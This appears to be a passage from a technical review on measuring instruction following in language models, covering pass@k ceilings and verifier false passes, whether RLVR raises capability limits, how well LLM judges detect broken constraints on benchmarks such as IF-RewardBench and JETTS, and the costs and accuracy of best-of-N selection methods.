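This correction does not apply to every oracle. If a correct verifier passes an explanation of photosynthesis for having fewer than 100 words, it will pass the same text every time. Pass@k therefore needs no held-out samples when the check is exact and the system delivers the answer that passed. Overstatement is a problem when the oracle picks something that will produce new answers, such as a model, a temperature or a number of votes, or when the score itself is noisy, as with an LLM judge's rating. For a noisy score, a second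 rating of the chosen answer, preferably from a different judge, gives a fairer estimate.

### False passes create a false ceiling

Verifier errors distort an oracle score more than an ordinary benchmark score, because a prompt counts as solved if any one of its samples passes. Suppose a verifier wrongly passes 5% of bad answers, independently each time. A model that never satisfies the constraint will score about 5% on single answers. With 64 samples per prompt, the chance of at least one false pass is 1 − 0.95^64, so the model's oracle score will be about 96%.

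If the same verifier passes every good answer and the selector picks at random among the answers that pass, the verifier would distort the earlier example with three groups of prompts as follows.

| | 8 samples | 64 samples |
|---|---|---|
| True ceiling | 70.8% | 75.0% |
| Ceiling according to the verifier | 80.6% | 99.1% |
| Chosen answers that are really good | 68.2% | 70.6% |

With 64 samples, the measured ceiling is 24 points too high, and the selected answers score below the true ceiling because some are false passes. Adding samples raises the measured ceiling and widens its gap from the true ceiling.

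Assuming that errors are independent is pessimistic for rule-based verifiers, whose errors tend to be systematic. If a verifier has the wrong limit for one prompt in 20 and accepts every answer to those prompts, the measured ceiling rises by at most five points, whatever N is. Other errors depend on a detail that varies between answers, like the long dashes that hid words from the word counter. These behave more like random errors, since each additional sample might include the detail. Fowler and colleagues' score of 100% is therefore somewhat suspect. If a verifier wrongly passed 1% of bad answers at random, 210 bad attempts would include at least one false pass 88% of the time.

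A practical safeguard is to read the passing answers on the prompts the model passes least often, where false passes make up the largest share. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, did this for maths, where a model can reach the right number through wrong working. They looked at school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset that a model answered correctly at least once but less than 5% of the time. For 24 of 25 such problems, at least one of the model's solutions had correct working. A similar audit of IFEval or IFBench would need to check that each answer both meets the constraint and responds to the request, since an answer like "Sunlight sunlight" counts towards pass@k.

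### Whether training raises the ceiling

Yue and colleagues used pass@k to study whether RLVR makes a model produce good answers more often on problems it could already solve, or enables it to solve problems it couldn't solve before. Pass@1 rises in both cases, but pass@k at a large k should rise only in the second, because a model that already succeeds occasionally will do so at least once in 256 attempts.

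In a comparison on maths, code and visual reasoning, models trained with RLVR did better than the original models at k = 1, but the original models overtook them as k rose, usually when it reached the tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts per problem, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems in Minerva, a maths benchmark, before training than after. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

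For example, suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and the second never. Its average single-answer accuracy has risen from 16% to 45%, but its pass@256 has fallen from almost 100% to 50%. Training made the model favor approaches that usually worked and stop using a rare one that the second problem needed.

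Two further findings from Yue and colleagues support this account. The original model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could, and it assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions. Reduced variety explains only part of the result, because raising the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the original's did not close the gap. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, did raise the whole curve.

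The replies disagree partly because they test different things. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found that three trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters kept a clear lead as k rose, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model's lead shrank. But its curves stop at k = 16, before most of the crossings that Yue and colleagues observed. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that the capability boundary can both shrink and expand, in two stages of training.

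*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. Its method finds problems near or beyond the limit of what the model can solve, provides guidance from a teacher on those problems, and then applies reinforcement learning. This shows that training with RLVR can raise the ceiling. It is weaker evidence against Yue and colleagues' claim about RLVR alone, because the teacher, as in distillation, supplies solutions that the model might never have found.

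None of these studies measures pass@k on text constraints at a large k both before and after training, so they provide no direct evidence for instruction following. *VERIF* measured pass@64 before training and pass@1 after it, which is compatible with either view. Pyatkin and colleagues applied RLVR to base models, which have had no training as assistants, and to instruction-tuned models. Qwen2.5-7B reached 87.8% on IFEval from the base model and 89.1% from the instruction-tuned one. RLVR can evidently bring out most of this ability without prior instruction tuning, but we can't tell from single-answer scores whether the base model would have passed the same prompts in 256 attempts.

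Zhang, Yin and colleagues come closest to testing the mechanism. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO, some constraints that it rarely met at the start barely improved. They then tried fine-tuning the model on about 900 successful answers to prompts with hard constraints before reinforcement learning. With the same reward, this raised the final strict IFBench score from 35.1% to 39.2% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 39.5% to 43.1% for Qwen2.5-7B. The successful answers came from the model itself, occasionally after the extra hint, so the fine-tuning mainly made rare successes common enough for training to reinforce. This supports the view that RLVR depends on what the model can already produce.

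A direct test would sample a model a few hundred times on IFBench before and after training, using constraints absent from the training data. The verifiers would need careful auditing first, because a model usually gives more varied answers before training. That variety could produce more kinds of false pass and make the ceiling look higher before training than after, even if training had taught the model something new.

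## Testing how well a learned judge detects a broken constraint

Many constraints have no verifier, so developers need a judge to check them. A judge that rates general quality well may still overlook a missing keyword or an eleventh sentence when the limit is ten. Developers can measure how often this happens with a few hundred labelled answers, which are worth collecting before using the judge to pick answers or supply rewards.

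### Designing the test

The developer takes instructions like those users will send and samples several answers to each from one model. Answers from different models also differ in style and fluency, so a judge could prefer the right answer for its style without noticing that another answer broke a constraint. People then split each instruction into constraints and label each constraint in each answer as followed or violated, without seeing the judge's verdicts. The developer uses these labels to measure how often the judge is right about a single constraint and whether it ranks the answers correctly.

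Suppose the photosynthesis prompt had only the word limit and the warm tone, and a model gave four answers. Answer A satisfies both constraints, B breaks the limit, C breaks the tone and D breaks both. A is better than the other three, and B and C are both better than D. Whether B is better than C depends on how much tone matters compared with length, so the test leaves that pair out. If the judge orders four of the five remaining pairs correctly and reverses one, its Kendall rank correlation is (4 − 1) / 5 = 0.6. A perfect judge scores 1 and random ordering averages 0. (The version in common use also adjusts for ties.)

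Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran this test on a large scale in *IF-RewardBench*, which has 842 instructions, with an average of 5.4 constraints each, and 6,011 answers. Sixteen models wrote the answers, but all the answers to any one instruction come from the same model. Just under half of the instructions are single messages. The others include a longer conversation or a system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions to the model. Existing scripts labelled the constraints they covered, and 22 students labelled the rest, with two students per answer and a third person resolving disagreements. Annotators then reviewed every pair of answers and kept the 71% for which they agreed one answer was clearly better.

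| Judge | F1, followed constraints | F1, violated constraints | Rank correlation, constraint by constraint | Rank correlation, whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.901 | 0.660 | 0.572 | 0.513 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.897 | 0.628 | 0.519 | 0.456 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.880 | 0.531 | 0.422 | 0.270 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 0.395 | 0.288 |
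| Qwen-3-32B | 0.853 | 0.336 | 0.285 | 0.129 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | – | – | – | 0.133 |

The humans in the first row are annotators who did not help make the labels. Even they score well below 1, so some of the judges' errors are on constraints that people disagree about.

### Followed and violated constraints

The judges differ little on followed constraints and a lot on violated ones. F1 measures how well a judge identifies one kind of case, and for violations it is

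F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + missed + false alarms)

A judge can have an F1 of almost 0.9 on followed constraints while missing most of the violations. Suppose a set of answers follows 75 constraints and violates 25. A judge catches 10 of the violations, misses 15, and wrongly flags 3 of the followed constraints. Its F1 is 0.89 on followed constraints and 0.53 on violations, which is close to GLM-4.6's real scores.

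In IF-RewardBench, 74.6% of the constraints are followed. A judge that called every constraint followed would have an F1 of about 0.85 on followed constraints and zero on violated ones. Qwen-3-32B's 0.853 on followed constraints is no better than that. (The comparison is approximate, because Wen and colleagues computed F1 for each example separately.)

Plain accuracy has the same problem. In *MCJudgeBench*, Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026) labelled 653 constraints as "yes", "partial" or "no", and 555 of the labels were "yes", so answering "yes" every time would be right 85.0% of the time. The most accurate judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 85.8% of the time, and GPT-5.2 with reasoning was right 80.9% of the time. These judges catch some violations, which a constant "yes" never would, but their accuracy hardly reflects this. Averaging F1 over the three labels is fairer. On that measure, Claude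 Sonnet 4.6 came first with 0.637, and a constant "yes" would score about 0.31. Most judges labelled partly satisfied constraints "yes" more often than "partial".

A judge's measured detection rate also depends on how the violations were produced. For *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) had strong models write one answer that followed a constraint and another that deliberately broke it. Four judges caught 98% to 99% of the violations but accepted only 85% to 91% of the compliant answers, the reverse of the usual pattern. A model told to break a constraint probably breaks it obviously, whereas one that tries to comply and fails tends to come close. Some of the supposedly compliant answers may also have broken the constraint, since Canaverde and colleagues checked only a subset by hand. Either way, a developer who tests a judge on deliberate violations is likely to overestimate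 how many unintentional ones it will catch.

When judges miss a violation, they are often too generous about what meets the constraint. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) summarises work by Mahmoud and colleagues, who sorted such errors into three kinds. In 36% of cases, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a compound requirement, such as one that mentioned only water when the prompt asked for both water and carbon dioxide. In 35%, it gave credit for a claim that the answer only implied, and in 29%, it accepted something merely related to the requirement. The proportions were the same for weak and strong judges.

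A single F1 score can also hide whether a judge tends to wrongly accept or wrongly reject. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) compared two systems whose F1 scores were statistically indistinguishable, but one wrongly rejected about 45 more criteria per run than the other. Wrongly accepted answers can do more damage in training than wrongly rejected ones, so it makes sense to report the two error rates separately.

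### Checking constraint by constraint

Wen and colleagues used general language models as judges in two ways. In one, the judge checked an answer against each constraint on a checklist, and the answer's score was the share of constraints it followed. In the other, the judge compared whole answers in pairs, and all the comparisons together produced a ranking. The checklist gave better rankings on average for every model in the table that they tested both ways.

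On single messages, however, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.561 with the checklist and 0.589 without it, and DeepSeek-V3.2 also did slightly better without it. The average gain comes mainly from conversations and system prompts, where a judge has to work out which constraints still apply. With system prompts, the checklist raised GLM-4.6's score from 0.189 to 0.409.

Part of that gain comes from the checklist, which settles conflicts between the system prompt and the user in advance. About a fifth of the instructions with system prompts come from a benchmark of such conflicts, where the system prompt might require three bullet points and the user five. The system prompt has priority, but most judges preferred the answer that obeyed the user. GLM-4.6's correlation on these instructions was −0.568, far worse than random ordering. The checklist contains only the constraints that apply, so the judge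 doesn't have to decide which to follow. People corrected every checklist in IF-RewardBench by hand. A deployed system would normally have to generate its own checklists, and would gain less if they included the wrong constraints.

Dedicated reward models did worst, and none of the eight that Wen and colleagues tested scored above 0.133. The models' training on people's preferences helps little here because the annotators removed pairs whose answers differed greatly in style or writing quality.

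Reasoning and repeated judgements help to some extent. Without reasoning, GLM-4.6's score fell from 0.422 to 0.284. Taking the majority of five verdicts raised it to 0.484, but Qwen-3-32B gained only about 0.01, and neither model improved with more than seven. Voting can only remove errors that vary between runs. Lee and colleagues ran each judge five times at a temperature of 1, and GPT-5.2 with reasoning changed its verdict on 14.7% of constraints, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning did so on 5.2%. In *Rubricon* (2026), GPT-5 mini's verdicts agreed on 97.2% of criteria across eight runs. Voting will not correct most of the mistakes of a judge that consistent.

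Judges also did worse when stronger models wrote the answers. A strong model breaks fewer constraints and its answers are more alike, so two answers may differ by only one subtle violation.

### Code and judges on hard constraints

The pilot for *VERIF* also tested judges on Peng et al.'s reward benchmark. The pilot's model-written code scored 60.6% on hard constraints, which looks better when compared with the judges' results.

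| Method | Worse answer breaks only hard constraints | Worse answer breaks only soft constraints | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code | 60.6% | 13.2% | 48.6% |
| QwQ-32B as judge | 31.5% | 48.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B as judge | 19.7% | 45.3% | 28.6% |
| Code for hard, QwQ-32B for soft | 61.3% | 48.1% | 58.1% |

Rule-based code is about twice as accurate as the better learned judge on hard constraints but nearly useless on soft ones. Using code for hard constraints and the judge for soft ones performs much better than using either alone.

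The absolute figures seem oddly low, since random guessing would pick the better of two answers half the time. Presumably each method scored the answers separately and a tie counted as a failure. When Wen and colleagues had QwQ-32B choose between the two answers on the same benchmark, it was right 63.7% of the time. The comparison between methods is therefore more informative than the percentages.

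QwQ-32B did particularly badly on keyword and length constraints, which Peng and colleagues attribute to trouble with counting. Language models process text as tokens, which do not line up with letters or words. In *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025), GPT-4o miscounted the letter "r" in 15.25% of 7,790 words. To count the words in a whole answer, a judge has to keep an accurate running total over a longer text. A rough estimate is enough to reject a 200-word answer when the limit is 100, but not to distinguish 97 words from 103.

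A judge that writes out its reasoning can still miss a broken constraint. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a letter had to be entirely in capitals and contain at least 40 Os. The first answer had 58 Os and met both requirements. The second had 60 but included some lowercase text. Qwen3-8B went through both answers line by line, counted 23 and 20 Os, overlooked the lowercase text, and chose the second answer partly because it had "more" Os.

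Judges can also match meanings when they should match words. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) asked an OpenAI model to check answers for words on a banned list. The model sometimes reported a banned word that was not in the answer, or flagged a word that was not on the list. A text search would make neither mistake. An audit found one of these errors in 16 of 18 verdicts, but it covered only verdicts on which two judges had disagreed, so this is not the judge's overall error rate.

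### Why IF-RewardBench found numbers easier than style

Wen and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. Their judges did relatively well on numerical and format constraints and worst on style and situation constraints, such as playing a character. Four differences between the studies explain much of the conflict.

The categories don't match. IF-RewardBench classifies keyword constraints as content, so its numerical group excludes one of the two types on which QwQ-32B did worst. That group includes easy counts, such as "provide two different solutions", as well as word limits.

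The two papers also gave judges different tasks. *VERIF* had them pick the better of two answers, so a judge that missed a small violation could not tell the answers apart. IF-RewardBench had them assess one constraint at a time, so a judge got credit for each blatant violation it recognised.

IF-RewardBench also used a different measure, the Matthews correlation coefficient, which corrects for most constraints being followed. It compared judges' performance across constraint types, whereas *VERIF* compared judges with code. A judge can be better at checking numerical constraints than stylistic ones and still be much worse at checking numerical constraints than a short program.

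Finally, *VERIF* used older and weaker judges than Gemini 3 Pro. This cannot be the whole explanation, because IF-RewardBench included QwQ-32B as well.

A newer benchmark, RuVerBench, supports the view that judges do well when the criterion is explicit. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Yangda Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected 2,458 human-labelled checks on research reports and records of coding agents' work. They scored judges by balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on satisfied and unsatisfied criteria. On research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 94.7%, level with the human reference of 94.5%. On the coding records, which are about seven times as long, GPT-5.4 reached 89.4%, against 90.5% for humans. Most judges found format and numbers easier to check than logic and facts. However, the number checks covered dates and figures in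 the text, not its length, and the researchers had removed subjective and compound criteria, so the results don't settle whether judges can count words or assess tone.

### RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2 (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a general benchmark for reward models and judges. Only one of its six subsets, precise instruction following, is built on hard constraints. It has 160 prompts from real users, each with an added constraint of the IFBench kind, such as "Answer without the letter u". Each prompt comes with four answers, one that passed verification and three that failed, so random choice scores 25%. The researchers also checked by hand that following the constraint hadn't made the passing answer worse in other ways.

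In mid-2025, the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 8B led the published table with 66.3%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro with 61.9% and Claude Opus 4 with 41.9%. Scores have since risen, and Wen and colleagues measured 79.4% for Gemini 3 Flash and 71.3% for GPT-5-mini. Gemini 3 Flash still failed on a fifth of the prompts, although a few lines of code could have labelled every answer.

The same Skywork model scored 0.133 on IF-RewardBench, so success at spotting a single broken hard constraint is evidently weak evidence that a model can rank answers to instructions with five constraints of several kinds.

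### Judges that run code

A judge that can write and run code can use it to count. Xu and colleagues gave judges a Python tool and measured how often they chose the better of two answers. One test used pairs of answers to IFEval prompts, where all the constraints are hard. The other used Peng et al.'s reward benchmark, where some are soft.

| Judge | IFEval pairs, no code | IFEval pairs, code | Peng et al., no code | Peng et al., code |
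|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.0% | 84.0% | 69.3% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.4% | 60.8% | 61.3% | 52.5% |
| TIR-Judge-Distill 8B | – | 85.7% | – | 74.3% |

The code tool helped Gemini considerably on hard constraints but not at all on the mixed benchmark. Qwen3-8B gained little on hard constraints and lost almost nine points on the mixed benchmark. When Qwen3-8B had to score each IFEval answer separately, the tool cut its accuracy from 57.4% to 34.0%. Access to code is evidently not enough if the judge writes poor checks or uses them where they don't apply.

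TIR-Judge-Distill is Qwen3-8B trained further on this task, first on examples from Gemini 2.5 Flash and then with reinforcement learning on about 26,000 sets of answers. It earned the full reward only if it chose the right answer, used the required format and ran at most three pieces of code without errors. On safety and general helpfulness prompts, it also had to avoid using code, which taught it when code doesn't help. Some of its training prompts had checkable constraints like IFEval's, so training on similar prompts probably accounts for part of the 85.7%. The gain on the mixed benchmark is better evidence that the skill generalizes.

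In a controlled comparison, Xu and colleagues trained judges on the same data with and without the code tool. The judges with the tool did better on instruction following and reasoning, while those without it did slightly better on chat and safety.

Combining a judge with code may be most useful for constraints that neither handles well alone. Wen and colleagues give the example "Generate 10 titles, each no more than 8 words". A program can count the words in a title but may not be able to separate the titles from any surrounding introduction and comments. A judge can copy the titles into a list for the program to count. The count will be exact even if the judge copies the wrong text, so a test of such a judge should include answers in which the titles are hard to pick out.

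## Selecting the best of N samples

Best-of-N selection can use a set of verifiers, a judge, a reward model or some combination. They differ in how much compute they need, and each lets through a different kind of bad answer.

### Eight answers to one prompt

Suppose a model answers the photosynthesis prompt eight times, the judge rates each answer from 1 to 10, and the reward model gives each answer a score with no fixed range.

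| Answer | Description | Words | "Sunlight" | Commas | Judge | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Accurate but flat | 94 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 1.1 |
| B | Charming | 103 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 2.6 |
| C | Warm and clear | 88 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 1.9 |
| D | Warm and clear | 97 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 2.2 |
| E | "Sunlight sunlight" | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | −4.0 |
| F | Friendly | 91 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 1.5 |
| G | Long and detailed | 140 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 2.8 |
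| H | Accurate but stiff | 79 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0.8 |

The best choice is C, which meets every constraint and also explains photosynthesis well.

The three verifiers need 24 quick checks and no model calls. They pass A, C, E and H but cannot rank them, so the selector has to pick one at random, and the user gets "Sunlight sunlight" a quarter of the time.

A judge that scores each answer separately needs eight calls. It gives B and D the same top score because it misses three extra words in one and a comma in the other.

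The judge could compare answers in pairs instead. Eight answers make N(N − 1)/2 = 28 pairs. The order of the answers often affects the verdict, so testers ask about each pair in both orders, which makes 56 calls. An answer earns a point for winning in both orders and half a point if the verdict flips. Suppose B wins with 6.5 of a possible 7 points. This separates B from D, but B is still three words over the limit.

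The reward model also scores eight answers, more cheaply because it writes no text. It picks G, the longest answer, which breaks two constraints.

The last option is to filter first and then rank. The verifiers remove B, D, F and G, and the judge scores the other four and picks C. This takes four judge calls, fewer than using the judge alone.

| Selector | Model calls, N = 8 | Model calls, N = 32 | Choice among the eight |
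|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiers | 0 | 0 | A, C, E or H |
| Judge, single scores | 8 | 32 | B or D |
| Judge, all pairs in both orders | 56 | 992 | B |
| Judge, knockout in both orders | 14 | 62 | Probably B |
| Reward model | 8 | 32 | G |
| Verifiers, then single scores | 4 | 16 | C |
| Verifiers, then all pairs in both orders | 12 | 240 | C |

(The last two rows assume that half the answers pass.)

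In a knockout, the loser of each comparison drops out, so N answers need only N − 1 comparisons. Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, ran knockouts among eight answers and had several judges, each assessing one aspect such as logical soundness, vote on each match. This method beat three alternatives in 14 of 15 combinations of model and task. The tasks were mathematics, chess and difficult multiple-choice questions, so the result may not carry over to word limits. With five aspects and both answer orders, the method also needs 70 calls for its seven matches, more than a single judge needs to compare every pair.

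Filtering needs a fallback for when no answer passes, such as keeping the answers that meet the most constraints. It also can't recover an answer that a verifier wrongly fails. If the word counter rejected C by mistake, the judge would never score it.

### Recovery and helpfulness

To say how good a selector is, one needs a baseline. Recovery uses random choice:

recovery = (p_selector − p_random) / (p_oracle − p_random)

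Here p is the average score of the chosen answers. A selector that performs at chance has a recovery of 0%, and one that matches oracle selection has a recovery of 100%. The normalised helpfulness score h in the JETTS benchmark has the same form but uses the greedy (temperature 0) answer as its baseline.

The two measures are easy to convert. If d is the recovery that the greedy answer itself would have, then

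h = (recovery − d) / (1 − d)

Helpfulness is therefore negative whenever recovery is below d, even if recovery is positive.

This happens in practice. Of the ten judges that Zhou and colleagues tested in JETTS, Skywork-Critic 70B had the best overall score for choosing among complete answers. Their appendix gives its results on IFEval, where it compared ten answers in pairs. The last two columns below are calculated from the others.

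| Model that wrote the answers | Random | Greedy | Judge's choice | Oracle | Recovery | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.8 | 72.8 | 71.3 | 87.8 | 18% | −10% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 81.2 | 84.3 | 82.3 | 92.4 | 9% | −25% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 79.4 | 80.2 | 82.6 | 90.0 | 30% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 83.4 | 83.6 | 85.4 | 92.1 | 23% | 22% |

The judge is useful for all four models when measured by recovery, but it makes both Llama models worse when measured by helpfulness. For Llama 3.1 8B, generating ten answers and making 90 judge calls gives a score 1.5 points lower than a single greedy answer.

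The right baseline is what the system would do without a selector. Recovery measures the selector's skill well because it doesn't depend on how the model behaves at another temperature. But helpfulness is usually more relevant to a developer deciding whether to deploy the selector.

### Judges as selectors on AlpacaEval and IFEval

The judges performed very differently on the two instruction-following datasets in JETTS. AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare each answer with GPT-4 Turbo's own, whereas IFEval checks answers with code. Selecting with Skywork-Critic 70B raised the AlpacaEval score of each of the four models by 8 to 11 points over the greedy answer. On IFEval, its effect ranged from a loss of 2.0 points to a gain of 2.4.

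The other judges show the same contrast. Averaged over the nine that compared pairs, selection lowered the IFEval scores of the two Llama models by 1.9 and 2.7 points and raised those of the two Qwen models by 0.9 and 0.7. Only a few judges were clearly useful. For example, the answers SFR-Judge 70B selected scored higher than the greedy answer for three of the four models.

One explanation is that AlpacaEval's scorer is also a judge, so it may give high scores to the same kinds of answers as the selectors. An answer that scores well with one language model will often score well with another, whether or not a person would notice the difference. Longer answers don't explain all of the gain, because Zhou and colleagues also found a gain in the length-corrected score. The judges' training had also emphasised this kind of general comparison.

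The greedy baseline also accounts for part of the gap. On AlpacaEval, a randomly chosen answer from either Qwen model beat the greedy one, by 2.9 points for the smaller model and 4.8 for the larger, so a selector with no skill could seem to help. On IFEval, the greedy answer was better than a random one for all four models, so the judges had to make up that difference before they could improve on the greedy answer.

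The judges selected worse answers when they scored each answer separately than when they compared answers in pairs. They scored answers from 1 to 5 and were so lenient that some regularly gave all ten the same high score. Depending on how these ties were broken, results could range from very poor to nearly as good as the oracle's. When SFR-Judge 70B chose among Llama 3.1 8B's answers to IFEval, its selections reached 74.7% with pairwise comparison but averaged 71.8% with separate scores, below the greedy answer's 72.8%.

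Reward models gave inconsistent results across the models that generated the answers. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model was the best of three for Qwen2.5 72B, raising the IFEval score from 83.6% to 86.0%, but the worst of the three for Llama 3.1 8B, where it lowered the score. A developer would therefore have to test a reward model on answers from the model it will be used with.

All ten judges and the models that wrote the answers date from 2024. Newer judges detect broken constraints better and would probably choose better too. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent IFEval result with a different kind of selector. Ranking answers by a score computed from a model's internal activations raised the pass rate by 5.2 points over random choice.

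### Agreement across prompts and within a prompt

Developers often test a judge by correlating its scores with reference scores over a whole dataset, but this can be a poor guide to selection. A judge that gives low scores to every answer on hard prompts and high scores to every answer on easy ones will correlate well with the reference. It may still fail to identify the best of eight answers to one prompt.

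*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) compared a judge's overall agreement with reference scores to its ability to pick the best answer to a prompt. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Three of the answers came from Llama 3.3 70B, one of them with a different system prompt, and the fourth came from a larger Llama model. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing the answer that GPT-5 scored highest recovered only 21.0% of the possible gain over random choice. It found the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing.

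Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variation in the reference scores and 74% in GPT-5's. These differences raise the overall correlation but don't help with selection, because the selector chooses only among answers to the same prompt.

Tied scores also made selection worse. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and it gave equal scores to 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt. Landesberg gives the example of four answers whose true quality is 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge scores all four the same, the selector picks at random, and the selected answer's quality averages 0.74.

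The reference scores are general quality ratings that came with the dataset, not verifier results. The study therefore measures how well GPT-5 reproduces another overall rating, and does not directly measure how well it judges word limits. Still, prompt difficulty can inflate agreement on instruction following in the same way. A judge that only recognised prompts with five difficult constraints, and gave every answer to them a low score, would agree quite well with the verifiers overall.

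Stronger judges did much better on a sample of 500 of the prompts.

| Judge | Correlation, all answers | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The results depend on the candidates as well as the judge. When Landesberg included a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although it had become no better at telling the four serious answers apart. Correlation and recovery also differed widely when all the candidates came from one model, as they usually would in practice. GPT-4.1-mini, choosing among four answers from Llama 3.3 70B on 24 prompts, had an overall correlation of 0.70 and a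 recovery of 2.2%. A high correlation evidently gave little assurance of high recovery, although the sample is far too small to put much weight on the 2.2% figure.

### Whether comparing pairs is worth the calls

In a separate test with two candidates at a time, Landesberg had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs, both by scoring each answer separately and by comparing the two directly. With separate scores, 59.8% of the pairs were ties and recovery was 21.1%. With direct comparison, 3.9% were ties and recovery was 61.2%. The separate scores evidently missed differences that GPT-5 could detect, because direct comparison was right 78.5% of the time on pairs that it had scored equally but where the reference preferred one answer. About 500 of the pairs included an unhelpful answer, which inflates both recovery figures.

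With four candidates, comparing pairs lost its advantage over single scores. GPT-4.1-mini's recovery on 100 prompts was 26.2% with single scores and 12.3% when it compared all six pairs. For GPT-5 on 40 prompts, the figures were 79.8% and 68.6%. Comparing pairs also used more than twice as many tokens, since each call includes two answers.

These samples are small, and GPT-5 scores 79.8% here but 21.0% on the main dataset, so the two tests are very unlikely to measure the same thing. The best-of-4 result is therefore weak evidence that pairwise comparison is worse, but it is a good reason not to assume that a gain with two candidates will hold with more. JETTS found pairwise comparison better with ten candidates, though its judges rated single answers on a five-point scale, which produces even more ties.

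Averaging repeated scores can break ties with less compute. Landesberg had the judge score each of four answers five times and averaged the results. The share of prompts with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%, and accuracy rose from 48.4% to 51.4%. Rescoring only the top two answers, and only when their scores were close, reached 51.0% with 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20. Accuracy rose by just three points with full rescoring, which suggests that ties were only part of the problem.

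### Judges with a list of criteria

The judges in those tests had to decide for themselves what made an answer good. In experiments with medical and scientific questions, Zhang and colleagues instead gave the judge a list of criteria written for each question. The judge, either GPT-OSS-20B or Qwen3-30B-A3B, gave each answer a single score from 0 to 100.

The chosen answers beat a single sampled answer in all 32 combinations of model, subject, judge and N. The average gain grew from 7.8 points with four answers to 17.2 points with 40. These gains suggest that a judge can select well when it knows exactly what the answer must contain.

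The comparison favoured the judges in two ways. They chose answers using the same criteria that GPT-OSS-120B then used to grade them. The baseline was also a single answer sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which is closer to a random choice than to the greedy answer in JETTS. However, a user's explicit constraints can serve as criteria, so a similar prompt might help a judge choose among answers to an IFEval prompt, at least for constraints that don't require counting.

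Judges were less reliable when they had to choose before an answer was complete. The same study tried beam search, in which a model writes several continuations at each step and a judge decides which to keep. When GPT-OSS-20B kept one of four continuations at each step, Llama 3.1 8B's score on the science questions fell from 55.1 to 40.5. Larger searches reduced the loss but did not eliminate it. Choosing early seems even worse for constraints on a whole text, because a judge cannot tell from the opening paragraph whether the answer will stay under 100 words.

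### Adding checks to a learned score

A verifier filter treats every hard constraint as compulsory. An alternative is to add the check results to a learned score. Peng and colleagues did this in *Agentic Reward Modeling* with a system called RewardAgent, which scores an answer y to a prompt x as

r(x, y) = λ · r_RM(x, y) + Σ w_i · a_i(x, y)

Here r_RM is the reward model's score, each a_i is the result of one kind of check, and λ and w_i are weights, which RewardAgent sets to 1. A language model reads the prompt and decides which kinds of check to run. To check hard constraints, it lists them, writes a Python function for each, and repairs any function that crashes. The result is the share of constraints that the answer passes. A second kind of check compares factual claims.

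Peng and colleagues tested RewardAgent on the answer pairs in their own reward benchmark. The version built on GPT-4o mini picked the better answer 75.5% of the time, but only 60.4% without the instruction-following checks. The checks helped most when the worse answer broke only one constraint, probably because the two answers otherwise look equally good. On those pairs, RewardAgent was right 78.0% of the time and the reward model alone 59.5%. When the worse answer broke two constraints, the figures were 69.2% and 66.2%. RewardAgent also chose better answers than its reward model did from sets of 32 on IFEval.

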